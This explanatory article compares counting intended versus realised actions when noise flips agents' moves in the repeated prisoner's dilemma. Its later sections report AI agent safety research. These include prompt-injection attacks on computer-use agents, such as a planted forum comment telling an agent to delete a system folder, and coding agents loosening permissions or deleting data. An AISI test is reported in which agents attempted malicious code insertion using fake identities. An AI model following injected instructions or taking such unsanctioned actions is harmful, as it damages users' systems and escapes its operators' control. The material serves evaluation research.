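# Evaluating agents by intended or realised actions when execution is noisy

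## Intended actions, realised actions and noise

Researchers often study cooperation by having agents play a simple game against each other many times. The agents may be people, short computer programs, learning algorithms or language models. Many of these experiments include noise, which means that the game occasionally, at random, replaces the action an agent chose with a different one. The action the agent chose is its intended action, and the action that takes effect is its realised action. Researchers can measure how cooperative an agent is by counting the cooperative actions it intended or those that were realised, and the two counts can differ.

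Suppose players A and B play four rounds. In each round, they simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). A always chooses to cooperate. B cooperates in the first round and then copies what A did in the previous round. In round 2, noise turns A's cooperation into defection.

| Round | A intended | A realised | B intended | B realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C |
| 2 | C | **D** | C | C |
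| 3 | C | C | D | D |
| 4 | C | C | C | C |

In the realised columns, each player cooperated in three of the four rounds, and A defected first. A therefore looks like the aggressor, and B looks like someone who retaliated once and then cooperated again. In the intended columns, A chose to cooperate in all four rounds, and B was the only player who chose to defect.

B defected in round 3 because it saw a defection in round 2 and could not know that A had chosen to cooperate. In a clean run, meaning the same two players in the same game without noise, both would have cooperated in every round. The single flip therefore had a direct effect, changing A's action in round 2, and an indirect effect, changing B's choice in round 3. Comparing A's two columns shows the direct effect. B's two columns agree in every round, so the indirect effect shows up only in a comparison with the clean run.

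### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

A and B are playing the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game for studying cooperation between agents with partly opposed interests. Each round pays as follows, with A's points first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the usual numbers. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a 2005 tournament of computer programs that used them, and *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) uses them for learning agents.

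In a single round, defecting scores more than cooperating whatever the other player does: 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other also scores less than cooperating, since a player who alternates between 5 and 0 averages 2.5.

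Repetition changes the calculation because a partner can answer today's defection tomorrow. Say that after each round there is a probability w that the game continues, and that the partner will cooperate until the first defection and then defect for good. A player who always cooperates with this partner expects 3 points a round, or 3/(1 − w) in total. A player who defects at once, and keeps defecting, gets 5 points now and 1 point in every later round, which comes to 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good when

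3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w),

which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2. If the game is at least as likely to go on as to stop, the threat of losing future cooperation outweighs the 2 extra points from defecting today.

The argument depends on the players not knowing which round is last. If they know, self-interested players defect in the last round because they can't lose anything later by doing so. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the second-to-last round, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people often cooperate even when they know the game's length. The argument also assumes that players defect only by choice, but noise can make a player defect by accident.

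### Execution noise

Execution noise randomly replaces an intended action with another action. When the only actions are cooperation and defection, a single number describes the noise, the flip probability ε, which is the chance that a player's intended action switches to the other one in a given round. Flips are independent across players and rounds.

As Mahadew and Shock set out, noise leaves both intended actions unchanged in a round with probability (1 − ε)². It flips only A's action with probability ε(1 − ε), only B's with the same probability, and both with probability ε². At ε = 0.1, the noise level in the tournament that Au and Nau entered, these probabilities are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, so nearly one round in five contains a flip. Even in the four-round example, the chance that noise leaves all eight actions unchanged is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

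Mahadew and Shock sensibly keep ε below 0.5. At 0.5, the realised action would carry no information about what the agent chose. Above 0.5, a realised defection would be evidence that the agent had meant to cooperate.

Payoffs depend on realised actions. In the example, A scores 3, 5, 0 and 3, and B scores 3, 0, 5 and 3. Both finish on 11 points, whereas they would have scored 12 each without noise. A scores highest in the round where noise overrides A's choice, so a player's score is a poor guide to what the player intended. Au and Nau distinguish the flip from a perception error because the flip changes the outcome. In a perception error, a player carries out the intended action but somebody else sees it wrongly.

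The definition so far does not specify who learns about a flip, and Au and Nau note that earlier work was often ambiguous about this. In their version, neither player can tell whether the other's move was an accident. In their example, Player 1 chooses C and Player 2 chooses D, but noise flips Player 1's move to D, so the outcome is mutual defection. Player 1, unaware of the flip, believes that Player 2 exploited a cooperator, while Player 2 believes that both of them defected. They therefore begin the next round with different beliefs about what has happened in the game.

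How much a player can work out depends on what the experimenter shows it. The four payoffs are all different, so a player who sees its own points each round can work out both realised actions. Player 1 would receive 1 point instead of the 0 it expected, and would know that its own action had flipped, but it could not tell from any payoff whether Player 2 intended to defect.

People care about each other's intended actions. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which noise sometimes flipped the action a player chose. In a companion experiment, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, kept the noise but let players see each other's intended actions. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without noise. Most subjects responded to intentions alone, so although the flips still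 changed the payoffs, they seldom affected how players acted afterwards.

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes supply information about their intentions themselves. Au and Nau quote a British officer's story from the First World War, in which soldiers on both sides were standing in the open on their parapets when a German salvo landed. A German soldier climbed back up and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. According to Au and Nau, the British believed him because the apology fitted how the German infantry had behaved until then.

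### Three meanings of "cooperative"

An evaluator who asks how cooperative an agent is might be asking about its realised actions, its intended actions or its disposition.

The realised cooperation rate, q, is the share of rounds in which the agent cooperated after noise was applied. Partners experience the realised actions, and the payoffs depend on them. The intended cooperation rate, p, is the share of rounds in which the agent chose to cooperate. In the example, A has p = 1 and q = 0.75, while B has 0.75 for both.

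A disposition, also called a strategy or policy, is the rule by which an agent turns what it has seen into an intended action. Au and Nau write it as a function from the history of the game so far to a probability of cooperating in the next round. A disposition alone does not determine how often an agent cooperates, because that also depends on its partner and the amount of noise. For example, B's rule yields cooperation in every round of a clean run against A, but against a partner who always defects, it yields one cooperation and then defection for the rest of the game.

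The intended record does not establish an agent's disposition either. In a clean run, A and B would produce identical records of four cooperations each, even though A would cooperate whatever B did and B retaliates against every defection. The flip in round 2 exposed the difference by presenting B with a defection, which it would not otherwise have faced.

A handful of dispositions recur throughout the literature:

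| Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Choose C in every round. |
| Always defect | Choose D in every round. |
| Tit-for-tat | Choose C first, then copy the partner's last realised action. |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Play tit-for-tat, but answer a defection with C some fixed share of the time. |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Choose C first, then repeat the last action if it earned 5 or 3 and switch if it earned 1 or 0. |
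| Grim trigger | Choose C until the partner's first realised defection, then D for ever. |

In the example, A's strategy is always cooperate and B's is tit-for-tat. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) list win-stay lose-shift (also called Pavlov) and added generosity among the known ways of coping with "random errors in implementing a choice".

These rules need to be defined more precisely when execution is noisy. For example, "repeat the last action" in win-stay lose-shift becomes ambiguous. If a player using this strategy chooses C against a cooperator and noise turns the C into D, the player earns 5, which counts as a win. If "the last action" means the realised one, which is the usual convention, the player now defects on purpose. If it means the intended one, the player keeps cooperating. These are different dispositions with the same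 name, so a description of an experiment should state which one the program used.

Generous tit-for-tat uses a random draw to decide whether to answer a defection with cooperation. The draw happens before the agent submits its action, so any resulting cooperation is intended. Execution noise covers only what happens to an action after the agent submits it.

That distinction is easy to miss with language models, because nobody wrote down the rule that the model follows. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) estimates ε as the fraction of ten rounds in which a model departs from the canonical rule that fits it best. The estimates range from 0.073 to 0.212, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.207 and GPT-5.4 Nano at 0.212. They may be useful for setting up a comparison, but they don't measure execution noise in the sense used here. A model that consistently followed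 a rule that isn't among the canonical ones would get a high ε even if none of its actions were flipped. The paper itself calls a symmetric flip probability "a coarse abstraction" of why a model's play departs from a rule. Such departures are better treated as part of the model's disposition until someone shows that the game carried out a different action from the one the model submitted.

### Selten's trembling hand

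Game theorists used the idea of a player who makes a move by mistake well before most of these simulations, but for a different purpose. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced it to rule out equilibria that rest on empty threats. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. *The ideas of Reinhard Selten* (Moldovanu and Ockenfels, 2016) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a market where the incumbent threatens a price war that would hurt both firms. "Stay out" and "fight any entrant" together form a Nash equilibrium. The incumbent loses nothing by making the threat, because the other firm never enters.

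Selten's first remedy, from 1965, required a strategy to be sensible in every part of the game, including parts that play never reaches. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, judged that this did not remove all the difficulties and proposed a stricter test, now known as trembling-hand perfection. In the market example, suppose the entrant means to stay out but enters by mistake with a small probability δ. The incumbent's plan to fight could now cost it money. For every δ above zero, the incumbent does better by planning to give way, so the equilibrium with the threat is ruled out. The test keeps only the equilibria that are limits of equilibria in the games with mistakes as the mistake probabilities shrink towards zero.

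The mistakes in Selten's theory resemble execution noise in that the player has the right plan but makes a wrong move. Selten uses these trembles to test plans, and his solution is the limit as the error rate goes to zero. In a simulation, the error rate ε stays at the value the experimenter set, so the flipped actions are part of the data. They affect every strategy, including those designed without noise in mind.

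Two grim-trigger players cooperate until noise flips one of their actions, which sets off permanent defection. If noise flips each action with a probability ε of one in a million, the first flip takes about 500,000 rounds on average. At ε = 0.1, it takes a little over five.

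## Choosing the measure that fits the question

Two grim-trigger players cooperate in every round without noise, but at ε = 0.1 they soon defect for good. Over a long game, their intended cooperation rate falls towards 0, while their realised rate falls only to about 0.1 because noise turns a tenth of their defections into cooperation. An evaluator could correctly report the pair's level of cooperation as 1, 0 or 0.1, depending on whether the question is how they play without noise, what they choose under noise, or what actions result under noise.

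| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| How much cooperation did the group obtain? | The group's realised cooperation rate and total payoff |
| Who was harmed, and how badly? | Realised actions and each player's payoff |
| How often did the agent choose to cooperate? | Its intended cooperation rate |
| What is the agent disposed to do? | Its intended actions, sorted by what it had just seen, with several partners |
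| How will it behave at another noise level? | Its intended actions in new runs at that noise level |

New runs are necessary because behaviour at one noise level is a poor guide to behaviour at another. Mahadew and Shock had two kinds of learning agent play against copies of themselves. One kind infers what its partner intended, and the other treats realised actions as intended. With the same planning and learning settings, both kinds reached mutual cooperation in 92% of rounds without noise. At ε = 0.1, the agents that infer intentions reached it more often than the others (74% to 58%), but at ε = 0.2 they reached it less often (13% to 32%). These are realised rates, but both kinds faced the same flip probability at each noise level, so the reversal came from their choices.

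### The case for intended actions

The intended action is the last thing in a round that the agent controls, whereas a realised score also depends on luck, which matters a lot in short games. If two agents always choose to cooperate and each plays ten rounds at ε = 0.1, there is a 69% chance that their realised cooperation rates will differ.

Intended actions also allow fairer comparisons across noise levels. An agent that always chooses to cooperate has an expected realised cooperation rate of 95% at ε = 0.05 and 80% at ε = 0.2, but its intended rate is 100% at both. Measuring intended actions removes only the direct effect of noise, however. A tit-for-tat player sees more defections at ε = 0.2 than at ε = 0.05 and so chooses to defect more often, which means its intended rates at the two levels are still not directly comparable.

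Another argument is that intended actions better predict future play. When players in the experiment by Rand and colleagues saw that a partner's intended and realised actions differed, they matched the intended action in their next choice 82% of the time. This makes sense in a repeated game, because players can reach the highest equilibrium payoff with strategies that ignore realised actions.

People behave differently when there is no next round. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 by choosing which of three dice to roll. The dice favoured a selfish, a fair and a generous split, but any die could produce any of the three. The second player could then respond. According to Rand and colleagues, 37% of responders based their response on the result alone, 47% on both the result and the choice of die,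 and none on the choice alone.

*To Punish or to Leave* describes a version of the dice game in which some responders could punish or reward the roller and others could decide whether to play with the same roller again. The researchers expected punishment to depend on both the die and the result. They expected partner choice to depend only on the die, because a person's intentions predict their later behaviour better than an accidental result does. An evaluator deciding whether to use an agent again is in much the same position as a responder choosing a partner.

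### The case for realised actions

Payoffs depend on realised actions, so the intended cooperation rate can miss a loss in payoff. In the more rewarding of the two games that Rand and colleagues used, mutual cooperation paid each player 6 points a round without noise. With their error rate of 1/8, two players who always chose to cooperate would average 5.25 points. Their intended cooperation rate is 100% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the 0.75-point loss.

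Payoffs are also needed to show who was harmed. When Mahadew and Shock paired their learning agents with win-stay lose-shift, mutual cooperation collapsed at every noise level above zero, but the learning agents' scores stayed high. The agents had learned to keep defecting while their partner alternated between cooperation and defection. If noise flips no further actions, the learning agent earns 5 points and 1 point in alternate rounds. Its average is 3, the same as under mutual cooperation, while its partner's is 0.5. Someone who looked only at the learning agent's score could mistake exploitation for successful cooperation.

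Robustness to error is a quality of an agent. Without noise, two players who always cooperate earn 3 points each per round, and so do two grim-trigger players. At ε = 0.1, the unconditional cooperators average 2.89 points each, while the grim-trigger players average 1.29 once they have turned on each other. The grim-trigger players' collapse would also show up in their intended actions, so this is mainly an argument for testing agents under noise. Scoring realised actions also includes the effect of the flips themselves. Whether that effect should count against the agent depends on where the errors come from. If the agent's own machinery produces them, they are a real weakness. In most simulations the experimenter adds them, so the agent deserves neither credit nor blame for them.

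Realised actions can also affect what partners do next, even when intentions are visible. Rand and colleagues estimated that about 15% of players in the less rewarding game were "punitive", meaning they treated a partner's accidental defection as a defection. In the more rewarding game, they estimated that about 19% were "tolerant", meaning they overlooked an intended defection that noise had turned into cooperation. Forecasting how these players will behave requires records of both intended and realised actions.

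### Objections to scoring intended actions

Scoring intentions doesn't excuse carelessness in a simulation where the experimenter fixes ε, because nothing the agent does affects the chance of a flip. Where an agent can prevent errors, the evaluator should report its error rate separately and count taking or skipping a precaution as one of the agent's choices.

For example, suppose an agent could give up 0.1 points a round to cut its own flip probability from 0.1 to 0.01. Each time noise turns the agent's cooperation into defection, a cooperating partner loses 3 points, so the precaution would save the partner 0.27 points a round on average. The flip also earns the agent 2 extra points, so a selfish agent has a reason not to take the precaution. Two agents could have identical intended cooperation rates even if only one took the precaution, but a record of the precaution would distinguish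 them.

A record of an AI agent's intended actions already includes much of what people call carelessness. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) collects harmful side effects of coding agents' work. Loosened permissions appear in 23% of its cases, and deleted or truncated data in 51%. In one case, an agent gave every user of a machine full access to some scripts and log files so that teammates would have "no access issues". The agent submitted the command and the computer carried it out correctly, so it was an intended action in the sense used here, whether or not the agent was trying to cause harm.

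*BARC-Bench* (2026) comes close to scoring precautions directly. It gives agents ordinary requests that would lead to harm, without warning them. An agent can pass by completing the task safely or by deferring, and the main safety score is the share of tasks on which all five attempts avoid a violation. The benchmark thus counts an agent's choice to go ahead when it should have stopped.

Motives are harder to judge. For *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), annotators had to decide, among other things, whether an agent had taken a harmful action deliberately or by accident while pursuing a harmless goal. Their agreement across four criteria was 0.453, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper describes this as sufficiently high for such a difficult task, but it is low enough that evaluators should keep judgements about motive separate from the record of what the agent submitted.

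An agent could also defect on purpose and pass it off as noise. This can fool someone who sees only realised actions. At ε = 0.1, even a player who always chooses to cooperate will defect in about one round in ten, so a few deliberate defections might not stand out. An evaluator can detect them by logging the agent's choices before applying noise.

Logging an agent's choices separates its actions from the environment's errors, but doesn't reveal whether its mistakes are honest. If a coding agent writes a bug, the log shows the faulty code but not whether the agent meant it to be faulty.

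An intended action still isn't a disposition, because it depends on what the partner did. One of Mahadew and Shock's agents, which planned only one round ahead, reached mutual cooperation in 99% of rounds with a copy of itself and in almost none with tit-for-tat. These games had no noise, so the agent's intended and realised actions were the same, and either rate would have given a completely different impression depending on the partner.

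What agents can see also affects how often they cooperate. At the same error rate, making intentions visible raised cooperation from 32% to 60% in Rand and colleagues' less rewarding game and from 59% to 75% in the more rewarding one. An intended cooperation rate therefore describes an agent in a particular setting. To describe the agent's disposition, an evaluator has to report how it responded to each kind of history, and include partners whose behaviour produces those histories.

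### Attempted and completed harm

The same distinction applies to harmful behaviour, where the attempt corresponds to the intended action and the completed harm to the realised one. An attempt might fail because the agent lacks skill or because a safeguard blocks it. A score that counts only completed harm misses these failed attempts, although they aren't random flips with a single ε to correct for.

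In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) scored intended and realised actions separately for computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They tested indirect prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent will read while doing another task. For example, a user might ask the agent to install software with the help of a forum page, where a planted comment tells the agent to delete a system folder first.

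The benchmark has 864 cases, which combine 9 ordinary tasks with 24 harmful goals in four versions each. In the main experiment, each agent started on the page containing the planted instructions, so that an agent wouldn't be counted as safe just because it failed to find the page. Scripts checked whether the agent had achieved the harmful goal, and a language model, GPT-4o, judged from the record of the run whether the agent had attempted it. The researchers ran each case three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once.

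| Agent | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, with its safety checks | 14.1% | 7.6% |

The ranking of the two Claude computer-use agents depends on the measure. The 3.5 version attempted more attacks than the 3.7 version but completed fewer. Someone choosing an agent for immediate use might reasonably have preferred the 3.5 version, but someone worried about what the agent would do if it were more capable should have preferred the 3.7 version.

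The gap was widest for attacks that aimed to steal private files. On two of the three web platforms, no agent completed any of these attacks, so a score based on outcomes would have been 0%, the best possible. Yet GPT-4o attempted 73% of them on one of those platforms and 88% on the other. Liao and colleagues attribute the failures to the number of steps involved, which matters less as agents improve.

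Two agents can also have the same completion rate for different reasons. The researchers selected 50 cases in which the attacks had worked especially well, ran agents from the beginning of each task and inspected the results by hand. The computer-use versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 each completed 25 attacks. In its other 25 cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the right page 15 times, failed to finish the attack 7 times and ignored the planted instructions 3 times. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the attack in all 25 of its other cases. Better computer skills would probably have made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more dangerous but would have made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.6.

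Attempt rates are less reliable than completion rates. Liao and colleagues used scripts to check completions partly because planted instructions can mislead a language model acting as judge, yet their attempt rate relies on such a judge. Researchers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) counts partly executed attacks together with fully executed ones, whereas *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) calls an action unsafe only if it produces a concrete harmful outcome. *The Shadow Self* (2026) has separate rates for risky actions an agent considered in its reasoning and those it went on to take. An action the agent only considered isn't an intended action as defined here, because the agent hasn't submitted it.

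Some agents refuse and act in the same run. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that 5–28% of the attacks the ASB benchmark scored as successful included a refusal. ASB counts an attack as successful once the agent calls a harmful tool, whatever else it writes. That is the right rule for intended actions, since the agent did submit the call, but the refusals are worth reporting too.

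Failed attempts can still be serious. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across seven models, with safeguards against misuse switched off. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to win over the project's maintainer, but a human reviewer rejected the code. The institute judged that the most serious attempts had failed, so a score based only on completed harm would have excluded them.

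## Recording both actions in a simulation

An evaluator can compare intended and realised actions only if the simulation saves both. One round runs in this order:

1. Each agent sees the history, or whatever part of it the experimenter shows.
2. Each agent submits an action. This is its intended action.
3. The program draws a random number for each player to decide whether noise flips that player's action.
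4. The resulting actions take effect. These are the realised actions.
5. The program pays both players according to the realised actions.
6. The program adds the round to the history that the agents will see next.

A careless program destroys the intended action in step 3:

```
action = agent.choose(history)
if random() < epsilon:
    action = flip(action)
history.append(action)
```

The third line stores the flipped action under the name that held the agent's choice. After that, no statistic calculated from the history can bring the choice back. Using separate names avoids the problem:

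```
intended = agent.choose(history)
flipped = random() < epsilon
realised = flip(intended) if flipped else intended
```

The log then needs one row per player per round. For the four-round game between A, who always cooperates, and B, who plays tit-for-tat, it looks like this:

| Round | Player | Saw | Intended | Flip | Realised | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | C | no | C | 3 |
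| 1 | B | – | C | no | C | 3 |
| 2 | A | C | C | **yes** | **D** | 5 |
| 2 | B | C | C | no | C | 0 |
| 3 | A | C | C | no | C | 0 |
| 3 | B | D | D | no | D | 5 |
| 4 | A | D | C | no | C | 3 |
| 4 | B | C | C | no | C | 3 |

The "Saw" column holds the partner's last realised action, which is all that tit-for-tat uses. For a language model, it should hold the full prompt, because the wording might affect the choice.

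The simulation fills the "Flip" column directly from the random draw, not by comparing the two actions, so a row where the column disagrees with the actions reveals a bug. The column also matters when noise substitutes a random action instead of the opposite one. If the substitute is equally likely to be either of two actions, it matches the original half the time, so a 10% chance of substitution gives a flip probability of 5%.

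### Noise in the Axelrod library

The Axelrod library is an open-source Python package for running repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It is named after Robert Axelrod, the political scientist who ran the best-known tournaments of computer programs playing the game. According to *A new preprint* (2025), more than 40 pieces of research have used the library, so how it keeps records affects many results.

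The Axelrod library applies noise at the same point as step 3. Its *Include noise* guide describes flips that apply to all plays "after they are delivered by the player".

Match results in the Axelrod library record realised actions. In an example from the library's *Creating Matches* guide, Cooperator, which always cooperates, plays five rounds at ε = 0.2 against Alternator, which switches between C and D. The result lists Cooperator's actions as D, C, C, C, D. Cooperator never chooses to defect, so noise must have flipped its action in the first and last rounds.

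Those flips are easy to spot only because Cooperator's rule is simple. In a second noisy match, the result lists Alternator's actions as C, C, D, C, C. If Alternator works by counting rounds, it chose C, D, C, D, C and noise flipped three actions. If it does the opposite of its last recorded action, it chose C, D, D, C, D and noise flipped two. A reader who knows the strategy's name would still have to read its code to work out what it chose.

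Each player also has a history of realised actions. The Axelrod library's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.titfortat* shows this in contrite tit-for-tat, a variant of tit-for-tat that keeps a second list of its own choices. If the latest entries in the list and the history differ, noise must have flipped the player's action. If the flip made it defect against a cooperator, it accepts the partner's retaliation without retaliating in turn.

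The second list comes from TrackHistoryTransformer, a wrapper that the Axelrod library's *Strategy Transformers* guide recommends for detecting noise. An experimenter can also put it around other strategies. The player's `_recorded_history` then supplies the log's intended column, and its `history` the realised column.

The guides don't specify whether the cooperation statistics count intended or realised actions. *Creating Matches* shows the cooperation count only for a match without noise. The Axelrod library's *Access tournament results* guide covers cooperation rates, first-round cooperation and several "morality metrics" calculated from cooperation, also using only noise-free examples. An experimenter can find out by running Cooperator for 200 rounds at ε = 0.1. The count would be 200 if the statistic uses intended actions and about 180 if it uses realised ones.

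The choice between intended and realised actions matters especially for the table that counts what each player did after each outcome, because that table looks like a direct description of the player's disposition. If it counts realised actions, a tit-for-tat player at ε = 0.1 will appear to forgive 10% of its partner's defections, and a reader could easily mistake it for generous tit-for-tat.

### Other kinds of noise

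Simulation designers use "noise" to mean several things. The noise setting in TACC's *Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*, an online simulator, flips the move a player chose, but the simulator describes it as simulating "errors or misinterpretations". A misinterpretation would be a perception error, which leaves the action and the payoffs unchanged.

The rules of *noisy game*, a tournament described on GitHub, use perception errors. Players know their own past moves but may see any of their partner's past moves incorrectly. The organisers draw the chance of an error at random between 0 and 0.5 and keep it fixed throughout a 300-move game. The rules don't list payoffs as something players see. This matters because cooperating gives the partner 2 points, so a player who saw its own points could work out what the partner had really done.

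With noisy payoffs, the action also takes effect as intended, but its payoff varies randomly. *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Evans and Sesmero, 2022) gives an example in which mutual cooperation pays 48 points, cooperating with a defector pays 13, and each player's payoff then changes by a random amount between −24 and 24. A cooperating player receives between 24 and 72 points if the partner cooperates, and between −11 and 37 if the partner defects. A payoff between 24 and 37 is therefore possible whether the partner cooperates or defects, with about a 27% chance in each case. In the paper's experiment, people cooperated less when payoffs were noisy, and more of them always defected.

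Execution noise can also be one-sided, so that cooperation can fail but defection can't. If cooperating means sending a parcel, the parcel might get lost, but a player who sends nothing won't send one by accident. A realised cooperation must then have been intended, whereas a realised defection could be a failed attempt to cooperate.

Two very simple agents are enough to tell most of these cases apart. In the table, every case with errors has an error rate of 10%.

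| Kind of noise | Realised cooperation if the agent always cooperates | Realised cooperation if the agent always defects | Extra item to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided execution noise | 90% | 10% | None |
| One-sided failure | 90% | 0% | None |
| Perception error | 100% | 0% | The partner's true last action, beside the one seen |
| Noisy payoffs | 100% | 0% | The payoff before the random amount |

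An experimenter also has to decide whether players know ε, whether they learn about their own errors, and whether they learn what their partner intended. These choices can matter as much as the noise, as Rand and colleagues found when they let players see each other's intended actions. The three choices give eight combinations, and a description of an experiment should state which one it used.

With language models, the prompt can settle these questions by accident. If it lists only realised actions, a model that relies on the prompt for its memory of earlier rounds will have no record of its own choices and may mistake a flipped action for one it chose. If it lists only the model's intended actions, the payoffs will sometimes not match the actions shown. The clearest prompt labels each action as chosen or realised and leaves out whatever the design is supposed to hide.

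### Hard cases of "intended"

Identifying the intended action requires a decision about where the agent ends and the game begins, which isn't always obvious.

**Random exploration.** Many learning agents occasionally try a random action to find out what it earns. Like the random forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat, these actions are intended, even if the agent rates another action more highly. An agent that explores in 10% of rounds, picking C or D with equal probability, will submit the action it rates lower in 5% of rounds. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent has learned should also log its preferred action, or switch off exploration during the test. Textbooks often write the exploration rate as ε, like the error rate, so a paper that uses both rates should give them different symbols.

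A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks among them at random. If a model has an 80% chance of answering "cooperate" to a certain prompt, whichever answer it gives is the intended action. The 80% describes the model's disposition, and a single answer reveals little about it. To measure the disposition, the evaluator has to repeat the prompt many times or, where the software allows it, log the probabilities directly.

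Sometimes a language model's reply contains no recognisable action, and the program substitutes a default so that the game can continue. The default is a realised action, but the agent didn't choose it. The log should keep the raw reply and mark the intended action as missing.

Suppose a model gives 90 readable answers in 100 rounds, and 81 of them are to cooperate. Its intended cooperation rate among readable answers is 90%. If the program defaults to defection when it can't read an answer and counts the default as the model's choice, the rate falls to 81%. Defaulting to cooperation instead raises it to 91%. The evaluator should report the 10 unreadable answers separately, because they may be more common in some situations, such as after a partner defects.

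Keeping the raw reply also lets an evaluator correct the log when the program misreads an answer. For example, if a model writes "I won't defect" and the program searches for the word "defect", it will record the opposite of what the model submitted.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote whole strategies in ordinary language, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into Python programs. When a program had a bug, the researchers fixed it by hand if the model's intention was clear, and otherwise deleted the strategy and generated another. This was reasonable because they weren't testing coding ability, but the strategies in their tournaments are therefore partly the researchers' reading of what the models meant. In a test of agents that write and run their own code, the buggy program's output would be the intended action.

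The Axelrod library can flip actions within a match or within a player, using a NoisyTransformer that wraps the strategy and flips its actions before the player submits them. By the definition used here, the action after the flip is the intended one, although an experimenter might be using the wrapper to represent faulty execution. In that case, the recording wrapper has to go inside the noisy one to record the action before the flip. Using the match's noise setting is simpler.

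Another wrapper in the library, ForgiverTransformer, turns a set share of a strategy's defections into cooperation. With this share at 10%, an always-defect player cooperates in about 10% of rounds in a match without noise. An unmodified always-defect player has the same realised cooperation rate in a match with ε = 0.1. Only their intended cooperation rates differ, at about 10% for the forgiving player and 0% for the unmodified one.

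### Learning from the chosen action

A learning agent should learn from the action it chose, even when noise replaced that action. Everything that happens between the choice and the payoff, including the noise, is part of the agent's environment, just as the partner's behaviour is.

Crediting payoffs to the realised action can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose that, counting effects on later rounds, a realised cooperation is worth 3 points to the agent and a realised defection is worth 2, so the agent should learn to cooperate more. It currently chooses C with probability 0.9, and ε = 0.1. In 100 typical rounds, it chooses C 90 times and D 10 times, and noise changes 9 of the C choices to D and 1 of the D choices to C.

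Policy-gradient methods learn by adjusting the probabilities of actions directly. In the simplest form here, the agent adds up the payoffs credited to each action and divides the total by the probability of choosing that action. It then raises the probability of the action with the larger result.

| Payoffs credited to | Result for C | Result for D | C minus D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen action | (81 × 3 + 9 × 2) / 0.9 = 290 | (9 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 0.1 = 210 | +80 |
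| The realised action | (82 × 3) / 0.9 ≈ 273 | (18 × 2) / 0.1 = 360 | −87 |

The agent becomes more cooperative, as it should, when the calculation uses the chosen actions. Using the realised actions instead makes it less cooperative, even though cooperation earns more reward. The second calculation is wrong because it divides by 0.1, the agent's probability of choosing D, although noise produced half of the 18 realised defections.

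A standard refinement subtracts the average payoff from each payoff before crediting it. The correct difference stays at +80, but the incorrect one becomes +164. The agent would move in the right direction, but about twice as far as it should.

Methods that estimate a value for each action are less affected in this example. If they credit payoffs to realised actions, they learn values of 3 for C and 2 for D. Choosing C actually earns 2.9 on average and choosing D earns 2.1, because noise sometimes swaps the actions. The ranking is correct, but the agent overestimates how much it gains by choosing C.

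The agent should still see realised actions in its history, because its partner may respond to them.

### Checks before trusting the log

A quick test is to run an always-cooperate agent at ε = 0.1. Its intended cooperation rate must be exactly 100%, and its realised rate should be about 90%. Over 1,000 rounds, the realised rate will fall between about 88% and 92% in 19 runs out of 20. If the intended rate is also near 90%, the program is saving the intended action after the flip. If both rates are 100%, the recorded realised actions don't include the noise.

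An always-defect agent should have an intended cooperation rate of 0% and a realised rate of about 10%. This second test is needed because a program that flips only cooperations would pass the first. For agents that both cooperate and defect, noise should flip about the same share of intended cooperations as of intended defections.

Flips should also be independent between players. At ε = 0.1, noise should flip both players' actions in about 1% of rounds. If the program uses one random draw for both players, it will flip both in about 10% of rounds and never flip just one. Each player's own flip rate would still look normal, so detecting this mistake requires counting the rounds in which both actions were flipped.

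The log should also be internally consistent. Applying the flip column to the intended actions must give the realised actions, and calculating payoffs from the realised actions must give the recorded payoffs. In a run without noise, the intended and realised columns must match in every row.

Clean and noisy runs should share random seeds. A seed is the starting value that determines a random number generator's sequence of draws. The Axelrod library's *Set a random seed* guide explains how to set one for a match and notes that noisy matches need one to be reproducible.

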